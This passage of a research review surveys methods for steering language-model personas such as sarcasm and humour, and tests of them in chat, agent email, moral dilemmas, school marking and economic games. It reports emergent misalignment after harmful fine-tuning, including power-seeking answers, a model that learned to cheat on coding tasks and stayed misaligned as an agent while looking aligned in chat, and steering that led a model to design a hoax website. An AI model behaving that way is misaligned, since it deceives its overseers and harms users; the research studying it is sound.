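| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 42.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 22.8 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
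| Three heads | 60.7 | 66.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Three heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 40.4 | 90.4 | 88.7 |

Steering the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen, including one tie, and in 9 of 12 on Llama, counting adding and removing each of the six personas as separate cases. All four exceptions involved adding a harmful trait: evil on Qwen, and evil, hallucination and sycophancy on Llama, though the gap for sycophancy was only 0.1. Adding passion to Qwen already scored 90.3 at the usual site, after the MLP, so steering the heads could raise the score only slightly, to 94.8.

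In these two models, head steering is equivalent to using a different vector at the same location as the second method in the table. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix before it joins the residual stream, so adding a fixed vector to three heads adds another fixed vector to the residual stream after attention. With this different vector, the humour score on Qwen rose from 29.6 to 60.7.

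This result supports the idea that ordinary vectors break text partly because they contain unrelated content. A vector computed from the residual stream includes every difference that earlier layers added, while the head vector includes only what three heads contribute. Izawa and colleagues give a similar explanation, that steering the residual stream amplifies noise unrelated to the persona. The experiment is close to the test this hypothesis needs, because it compares a cleaner vector with an ordinary one over the same range of coherence.

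The size of the advantage is less certain. The score counts only the settings the researchers tried, which included at least 13 strengths for the heads and 11 for the residual stream. Humour also rose more gradually with head steering, so more of the head settings probably kept coherence above 80. Finer steps might have raised the other methods' scores. On Llama, the researchers steered the residual stream at layer 14, chosen for its attention output, although Anthropic's search had favoured layer 16. Still, head steering had a similar lead for humour under a more pessimistic version of the score, with 40.8 against 13.3 for the next best method on Qwen and 47.1 against 20.1 on Llama.

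Head steering therefore removes much of the trade-off for humour, but far from all of it. Its average of 60.7 is well below the 87.9 that Qwen scored on the recycling question when told to be funny, with coherence just under 80. That was only one answer, but it suggests that even the best of these vectors may not beat a prompt.

### Harmful traits and larger models

Izawa and colleagues report that head steering generally preserved performance best when they removed traits or added personality traits. When they added harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. They infer that harmful behaviour depends on computations that partly overlap with those used for factual reasoning and instruction following.

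The captions to the paper's detailed plots state more broadly that steering the residual stream did better on both tests when traits were added. If this includes humour, head steering would keep the text less readable than residual-stream steering does. Its value for sarcasm would also be harder to predict, because sarcasm combines a playful style with some of the hostility of the harmful traits.

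The three-head pattern only partly held in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found heads that strongly affected personas in both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, which uses only part of its weights for each token, but these heads were spread over several layers. Steering worked at six attention layers between 18 and 28 in Gemma and at layers 27, 32 and 39 in Qwen3, with the best layer depending on the trait. In Qwen3, the contribution scores did not fully predict which heads would work.

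Narrower edits may also be less necessary in some larger models. On Gemma, coherence did not fall even when steering the attention output raised the trait as far as it would go. Izawa and colleagues did not repeat the five-way comparison on either model, so it is unclear whether steering only a few heads would still have an advantage.

### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can also get a cleaner vector by building it from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. The autoencoder rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number gives the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction in the model's activations. If one feature tracks mockery and another tracks exclamation marks, researchers can strengthen the first without changing the second.

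A common method, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also uses, is to clamp a feature, or hold it at a chosen value. If z is the feature's current value, α the chosen value and d the feature's direction, clamping changes the activation to

h′ = h + (α − z)d

Suppose the mockery feature has a value of 1 at one token and 5 at the next. Clamping it at 6 adds 5d at the first token and d at the second, so the edit is smaller where the feature is already strong. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) instead builds a steering vector from the few features that differ most between texts with and without a behaviour. This vector should be less entangled with unrelated attributes than a difference in means.

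*Mind the Performance Gap*, by Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, found that steering with features still caused damage. The researchers tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, which takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them and calculates a value for each. They tried 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and asked the models to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

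| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
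| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Requests for humour were among the most harmful. On the 8B model, Auto Steer reduced coherence to 1.4 and accuracy to 32.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Requests for a professional or analytical manner did less harm, probably because the models already answered exam questions that way.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance, but their prompts hardly changed the models' behaviour, which is partly why they preserved coherence. The prompts raised the average score by 0.20 on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B model. Auto Steer ran only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have produced a similarly small change with less damage. On the 8B model, Auto Steer combined with a prompt gave better results than Auto Steer alone on all three measures, so a weak edit plus a prompt may be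 worth testing.

These results also help explain why Izawa and colleagues found almost no change in MMLU scores. When a model has to write out its reasoning, incoherence can spoil its answer. Sprejer and colleagues also counted a response as wrong if it gave no answer in the required form. Answers with a coherence score near 1 were right only 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those with a score of 5. The two experiments used different edits and strengths, so they don't prove that written reasoning accounts for the difference. But asking for reasoning should make MMLU a better test of steered models.

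The choice of features may be another reason for Auto Steer's poor results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates features that mainly respond to the input from those that affect the output, and attributes earlier disappointing results to how researchers chose features. A feature that detects sarcasm in a user's message may do nothing to make the reply sarcastic. Auto Steer selects features that distinguish two sets of examples, so it could easily include some that only detect the behaviour. *Steering LLMs?* also argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The results of Sprejer and colleagues are therefore evidence against only one tool at one setting, and well-chosen features might still reduce the trade-off for humour or sarcasm.

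### Rotating activations instead of adding to them

Adding a vector can make an activation much longer. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) avoid this by rotating the activation within a plane that contains the direction for the behaviour and a second direction at right angles to it. They turn the part of the activation that lies in this plane to a chosen angle and leave the rest unchanged.

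Suppose an activation has length 10, with a component of 3 along the sarcasm direction and 4 along the second direction. The part in the plane of these two directions has length 5. Rotating it fully towards sarcasm gives components of 5 and 0, and rotating it to 60 degrees from sarcasm gives 2.5 and 4.3. Any rotation in the plane keeps the total length at 10. Adding a sarcasm vector of length 8 instead would raise the sarcasm component to 11 and the total length to 14.6.

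Rotation thus limits how far the edit can go. In this example, the sarcasm component can never exceed 5. The limit also makes the method weak when only a small part of the activation lies in the plane. Full rotation erases whatever the second direction represented. Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation after every normalisation step, which spreads small edits throughout the model.

Changing the angle can change the kind of reply as well as its strength. In one example, Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5 7B to create a hoax website. At 20 degrees it refused. At 100 degrees it described what such a site might look like, and at 200 degrees it began to design one. At 300 degrees it refused again, but offered to help with a website about spotting misinformation. Similarly, a user who changes the angle to make sarcasm milder might get a different kind of reply instead.

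Vu and Nguyen report strong control over behaviour with little loss of general performance in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured performance on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. At 60% accuracy, each benchmark score has a standard error of about 5 points, so small losses would be hard to detect. They also used perplexity, which did not reliably track coherence in the experiments of Izawa and colleagues. They demonstrated the method mainly on refusal but also on emotion, which is closer to tone but still different from sarcasm.

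If rotation reduces damage, it may do so by limiting the size of the change rather than by keeping the activations' length fixed, since Aparin and Gaintseva got lower perplexity when they let that length grow.

*Angular Steering* also has an adaptive version that rotates only activations already pointing towards the behaviour, and the later *Selective Steering* (2026) rotates activations only at selected layers. The adaptive rule seems better suited to removing sarcasm than to adding it, because a plain answer may contain few activations that already point towards sarcasm. It remains unknown how much rotation reduces the trade-off for a tone trait. Measuring this would require comparing written answers produced with rotation and with ordinary steering at equal trait strength.

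### Capping movement along a direction

Activation capping limits the edit in a different way, by changing an activation only when it crosses a threshold. Let v be a direction of length 1 and τ the highest component allowed along it. Capping replaces h with

h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

If v is the sarcasm direction and τ is 4, a token with a sarcasm component of 3 is unchanged, while one with a component of 9 moves down by 5, to 4. A steering vector of −5 would have pushed the first token to −2, even though it needed no correction.

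Work on the Assistant Axis (2026) uses capping to keep a model close to its default character. The axis is a direction that separates the usual assistant from other characters a model can play. The cap sets a lower limit along this axis and corrects activations that move too far from the assistant end. This may help stop a model from drifting into an unwanted character, but it might also weaken a sarcastic persona, which could itself count as drift.

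Setting a minimum could also add sarcasm. With a minimum of 4, a token at 1 would move up by 3, while a token at 6 would stay unchanged. This would avoid exaggerating answers that were already sarcastic, a common problem with strong steering. But it would make the largest changes where the model was least inclined to be sarcastic, such as in a reply to someone whose father has just died.

The closest test of a trait is the 15-turn openness experiment by Baines and colleagues, but it did not include ordinary steering, so it can't show whether capping does less harm to coherence. Openness is also a broader trait than a tone of voice such as sarcasm. A simple test would compare coherence after capping sarcasm and after subtracting a sarcasm vector, at settings that leave equal sarcasm.

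### Training a model to tolerate steering

The methods above change the edit, but Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, changed the model so that steering would do less harm. They wanted to let developers make a deployed model more cautious when a request looked suspicious. Steering vectors strong enough to do this also made the model's answers to ordinary requests worse, in some cases by a full point on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 scores written conversations.

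Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model while a steering vector is active. On harmless requests, the training penalises any difference between the steered model's word probabilities and those of the original model without steering. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Partly" 90% of the time and "Congratulations" 10% of the time, while the steered model does so 60% and 40% of the time. The divergence is

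0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31

Training reduces this number by bringing the steered model back towards the original probabilities.

Stickland and colleagues trained a rank-128 adapter for Llama 2 7B. During training, they varied the steering vector and its strength, and sometimes left the vector out so that the model would also work normally without steering. Their best method reduced successful jailbreaks by 44% and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 1.5%. When steered against sycophancy, the model with this training chose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct answer more often than the model without this training at the same steering strength.

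For safety, the method therefore removed most of the measured trade-off on a test of full written answers. However, Stickland and colleagues also trained adapters on the same harmless and harmful replies they had used to make the vectors. This improved resistance to jailbreaks without reducing general ability, so steering was not the only way to get a good balance.

The method is a poor fit for sarcasm, which the paper did not test. It trains the model to ignore steering on ordinary requests. Steering still affects the model's responses to jailbreaks because jailbreaks look unlike the requests in the training data. A request for sarcastic advice about a shrunken jumper is ordinary, so the training would tend to remove the sarcasm along with the damage from steering.

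Two later methods, Anthropic's preventative steering and the SPLIT objective of Xu and colleagues, use parts of the idea. SPLIT suits sarcasm better because it trains the edit instead of the model, so it can preserve good writing without teaching the model to ignore the edit.

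## Tests outside ordinary chat

Most tests of an edited model score its replies to questions. Assistants also write emails, weigh up dilemmas and mark students' work, and an edit that seems to work without side effects in chat may weaken in these tasks or change something else. Models with whole-persona adapters showed much less of the persona when working as agents, and the sarcastic adapter had side effects that ordinary benchmarks would not detect. Steering vectors lowered the quality of some written answers and sometimes changed a model's wording more than its choices.

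### Emails written by an agent

Other researchers have since tested ten of the persona adapters that Maiya and colleagues released, including the sarcastic one, on all three base models, using the original persona classifier.

They first repeated the chat test with 300 user prompts per persona. They then gave the same models a long system prompt that listed tools, and a task to carry out. Each model called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email, and the classifier scored the email's body.

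In chat, the fully trained models had F1 scores of 0.94 on Llama, 0.91 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen, all within 0.04 of the original results. In the emails, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. That is still well above the 0.09 expected from guessing among the 11 personas. It is also above the 0.18 to 0.26 that distillation alone achieved, so introspection helps outside chat too. The drop varied a lot between personas, so the averages can't show how much of the sarcasm survived.

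In a follow-up experiment, the researchers removed the agent instructions from the system prompt and asked the model only to draft the email. Most of the gap came from the agent set-up, and only some from the email format. This suggests that the main cause was not the classifier, which had learned from chat answers and might have missed a character that a human reader would notice in an email.

It is also debatable whether the trait should persist outside chat. Suppose the owner of the ruined jumper asks a sarcastic assistant to email the shop for a refund. The owner may enjoy being teased in chat but still want a polite email, in which case the model is right to drop the sarcasm. Losing the trait would be more worrying if the persona were meant to make the model kinder or more honest.

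An adapter trained on chats may add less of the trait when the input looks like a log of tool calls. A steering vector adds the same amount in both settings, so the trait might weaken less. This experiment did not include steering. However, in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiments, one set of trained vectors made Llama produce degenerate answers when it acted as an email agent.

Broader training data may help. In its work on Claude's values, Anthropic found consistent improvements from simple additions to the data, such as tool definitions the model didn't need to use. It is unclear whether such additions would also help with a tone such as sarcasm.

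Chat tests can also miss a trait that a developer has tried to remove. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned as an agent.

### Sarcasm and misalignment in moral dilemmas

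Lowering Llama's agreeableness made it comply with more harmful requests, which raises the question of whether a sarcasm adapter might do similar harm. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint under review, comes close to answering this. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to Qwen2.5 7B with each of the 11 released adapters. Another model then judged which of two answers better fitted a given constitution. The edited models, the unedited model and three commercial models each served as judge.

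The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo scores, a scale best known from chess. Here, a 120-point lead means about twice the underlying score. Training on a constitution raised a model's score for that constitution by 156 points on average, so the adapters mostly worked as intended. But on the misalignment constitution, the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the unedited model, while the model trained to be misaligned scored only 115 points above it.

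The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the researchers put the sarcasm constitution in the unedited model's system prompt instead. The prompt made the model very sarcastic, but the judges read its answers as obvious irony and exaggeration, not quiet malice. The same description of sarcasm can produce the trait without the side effect, which suggests the adapter learned something extra during training. The comparison would be stronger if the prompt and the adapter had produced equally sarcastic answers.

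The size of the side effect is less certain than its direction. The scoring method gives more weight to judges whose own answers fit the constitution, so the most misaligned models have the most influence on misalignment scores. The researchers acknowledge that these models may be poor judges. Some of the harm may also come from further training itself, whatever the trait, since every adapter except the one for goodness lowered the model's goodness score.

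A system prompt might offset the side effect, but it could also remove the sarcasm. A smaller test combined three adapters with three prompts. The choice of adapter accounted for 71% of the variation in sarcasm scores but only 43% in misalignment scores, with the prompt accounting for the rest. A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned adapter's malice and most of its sarcasm.

### The sarcastic persona after harmful fine-tuning

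Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Context Awareness* (2026), a post by participants in the AI safety training programme ARENA, examined whether a persona adapter protects a model against it.

The participants took the released adapters for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned the models further on four harmful datasets, each used separately: insecure code, reckless financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. This follows the post's detailed account, which fits the results better than an early summary that describes the data as insecure code. The insecure code had little effect, so the main results cover the other three datasets.

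For each persona, the model gave 1,200 answers to general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and a score of 30 or below counted as critically misaligned.

On Qwen, every persona did better than the model without one. The sarcastic persona averaged 85.4, against 80.0 without a persona, and 5.3% of its answers were critically misaligned, against 7.0%. On Llama, most personas also helped, and the loving and goodness personas produced no critically misaligned answers. But *Context Awareness* reports that the sarcastic persona did worse on Llama than no persona, averaging 65.9 against 85.0, and that 17.2% of its answers were critically misaligned.

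The fall from 7.0% to 5.3% on Qwen could be due to chance, because it is less than twice the standard error even if all 1,200 answers are independent. A commenter on the post also suggested that any earlier fine-tuning, whatever character it taught, might make a model harder to change, and proposed training a control on neutral data first. Neither doubt applies to the sarcastic Llama, whose score moved much further and in the other direction.

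A more serious concern for Llama is that the judge may have taken sarcastic bad advice literally. In preliminary checks, three other judge models ranked the personas consistently, but they could have made the same mistake. The results for insecure code count against this explanation, since the post reports alignment above 94% for all models trained on that data. If those models include the sarcastic Llama, its sarcasm alone did not lower the score much.

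The participants suggest that sarcasm training teaches a model to say the opposite of what it means, which makes harmful answers easier to produce in Llama. A commenter suggests that blatantly bad advice looks like sarcasm, so training on it could strengthen a sarcastic character the adapter had already established. Neither explanation accounts for the Qwen results. The second is easier to test because, if it is correct, a sarcastic model should be more vulnerable to training on obviously bad advice than on subtly bad advice.

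### Different kinds of sarcasm

Birardi, who co-wrote the post, looked at the lowest-scoring answers and reported that Llama's were often repetitive and sneering, with many phrases such as "Oh yes" and "Ah yes" and contempt for everything. Qwen's often showed changed values, including authoritarian views on gender roles and a desire for power, but were not very sarcastic.

This suggests that "sarcasm" may not correspond to the same direction in both models, or even to a single direction within one model. A person can be ironic without malice, or use irony to insult someone. In Llama, the adapter may have tied irony to contempt, so that harmful training strengthened both. In Qwen, the harmful training may have changed the model's values without involving sarcasm. If so, a sarcasm vector computed from the edited Llama's answers could contain hostility that a vector from Qwen's answers would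 not.

But selected samples are weak evidence. The lowest-scoring answers may not resemble typical ones, and "often" could mean a third of them or nearly all. Each base model also wrote its own rejected answers and introspective material, so the two adapters learned from different text and could fail differently even if both models represented sarcasm the same way. Blind ratings of irony and contempt in a random sample would show whether the difference is real.

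*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, provides more systematic evidence. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that most strongly steer a model towards misalignment. The strongest responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Three others respond to sarcasm: one to sarcastic advice, one to satire in reported speech and one to sarcasm in fiction. Features for understatement, scathing reviews and "what not to do" are more loosely related to sarcasm.

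These features show that sarcasm is closely connected with misalignment in that model, and that the autoencoder needs several features to describe it. They don't prove that each kind of sarcasm can be steered separately, because an autoencoder may split one concept into several features that point in similar directions. All three sarcasm features were also among those that produced misalignment, and a harmless kind of sarcasm would be more likely to appear among features that didn't produce it.

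Birardi proposes training a sarcasm adapter on a constitution that explicitly separates ironic style from contempt and from approval of harm. Comparing it with the original adapter after the same harmful fine-tuning would show whether contempt caused Llama's failure.

### Written answers to school questions

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, tested steering on short written answers. They computed persona vectors for seven traits, including humour and impoliteness but not sarcasm, and steered three models towards and away from each trait. The models answered ten science and English language arts questions for pupils in grades 8 to 10, and were given the marking rubric with each question.

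Each model wrote 1,500 answers, ten per question for each of the 14 steered versions and the unsteered one. GPT-5.2 scored them using the rubric, and Wu and Henriksson converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Trait with the largest effect | Change in mark | Steered versions with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | humorous | −0.420 | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen3 32B | hallucinating | −0.063 | 0 of 14 |
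| gpt-oss-20b | evil | −0.443 | 7 of 14 |

Steering Qwen3 4B towards humour, the closest of these traits to sarcasm, lowered its score by 42% of the available marks. Any marks a strict marker took off for jokes in a school answer can't explain the whole pattern, because steering the same model towards seriousness, the opposite of humour, also lowered its score and was among the more harmful of the opposite directions. Wu and Henriksson conclude that the vectors often disrupted the answers instead of controlling their style. The faulty answers included invented evidence, contradictions and leaked planning notes.

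The damage was much greater in language arts than in science. On Qwen3 4B, steering towards a trait changed marks, whether up or down, by an average of 0.261 in language arts and 0.070 in science. On Qwen3 32B, the averages were 0.105 and 0.010. Even the most harmful traits hardly affected marks on a question about how substances cross cell membranes. Science rubrics accept few answers, while an essay on a story requires the model to select evidence and build an argument. A developer who tested a humour vector only on factual questions could therefore miss most of the damage.

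The differences between models are harder to interpret. Wu and Henriksson used a coefficient of 2 for all three and did not rescale the vectors. The same coefficient may have been a large push for Qwen3 4B and a slight one for Qwen3 32B, so the results don't show that the larger model could be equally humorous with less harm.

Steering also changed how the models marked answers. Each model graded all 4,500 answers in each of its 15 versions. Versions steered towards evil or impoliteness tended to mark more harshly, and those steered towards goodness or optimism more generously. In the two Qwen models, steering moved the average mark by no more than 0.030. The impolite version was the harshest for the smaller Qwen model and the humorous version was the harshest for the larger one, so a tutor steered towards either trait might also mark slightly more harshly.

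The effect was much larger on gpt-oss-20b, where steering away from evil raised the average mark from 0.525 to 0.758. Within each model, the shift was similar for all the simulated students, so a school could detect it by having the steered model mark answers that people had already graded.

### Words and choices in games

A judge model's trait score may reflect how an answer sounds more than what the steered model decides to do. Sun and Zhang (2026) measured both in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They computed vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen2.5 7B, then had the steered model play simple games involving money or cooperation. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response for the trait and separately extracted the steered model's decision.

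In the dictator game, the model received $100 and chose how much to give to another player, who had no say. Without steering, it gave $15 on average. With the altruism vector at a coefficient of 3, it gave as much as $55, so the vector changed the model's decision as well as its justification. Subtracting the vector was less reliable, because beyond a coefficient of −2 the model began to offer more money again, both in this game and in one where the other player could reject the offer.

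In the apology game, the model had cost the other player $100 and decided how much to repay. As the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, the altruism rating of the model's words tripled, but its repayment rose by only half. Incoherence may explain some of this gap, since at high strengths the model's stated reasons sometimes contradicted its choices, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

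Sun and Zhang kept the steering coefficient between −3 and 3, but steering for forgiveness still sometimes moved the model's words and choices in opposite directions. In one game, the model could invest up to $100 with a partner who had previously kept everything. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. Under strong steering, the model talked about rebuilding confidence but invested only about $30, less than without steering. The judge rated these answers as highly forgiving.

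The amount invested is a debatable measure of forgiveness, since a small investment might be a sensible first step after a betrayal. The result was clearer in another game, where the model could pay $5 to make a player who had taken too much lose $15. Its choices also became less forgiving there as the vector grew stronger.

Fierro and Roger had found that persona vectors affected tone more than content, which fits the forgiveness results better than the altruism ones. Sun and Zhang also found that a model's own altruism was partly separable from its expectations of others. A vector for expecting altruism changed the model's predictions about other players more than the ordinary altruism vector did.

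Adding altruism should change what a model does, but a developer who adds sarcasm usually wants to change only how it talks. The same games could test whether the sarcasm edit also changes what the model does. If a sarcastic model still gives $15 in the dictator game and repays the same amount after causing a loss, the edit probably hasn't changed how it treats others. If it gives less, the edit has also made it somewhat more hostile, even if every answer reads well.
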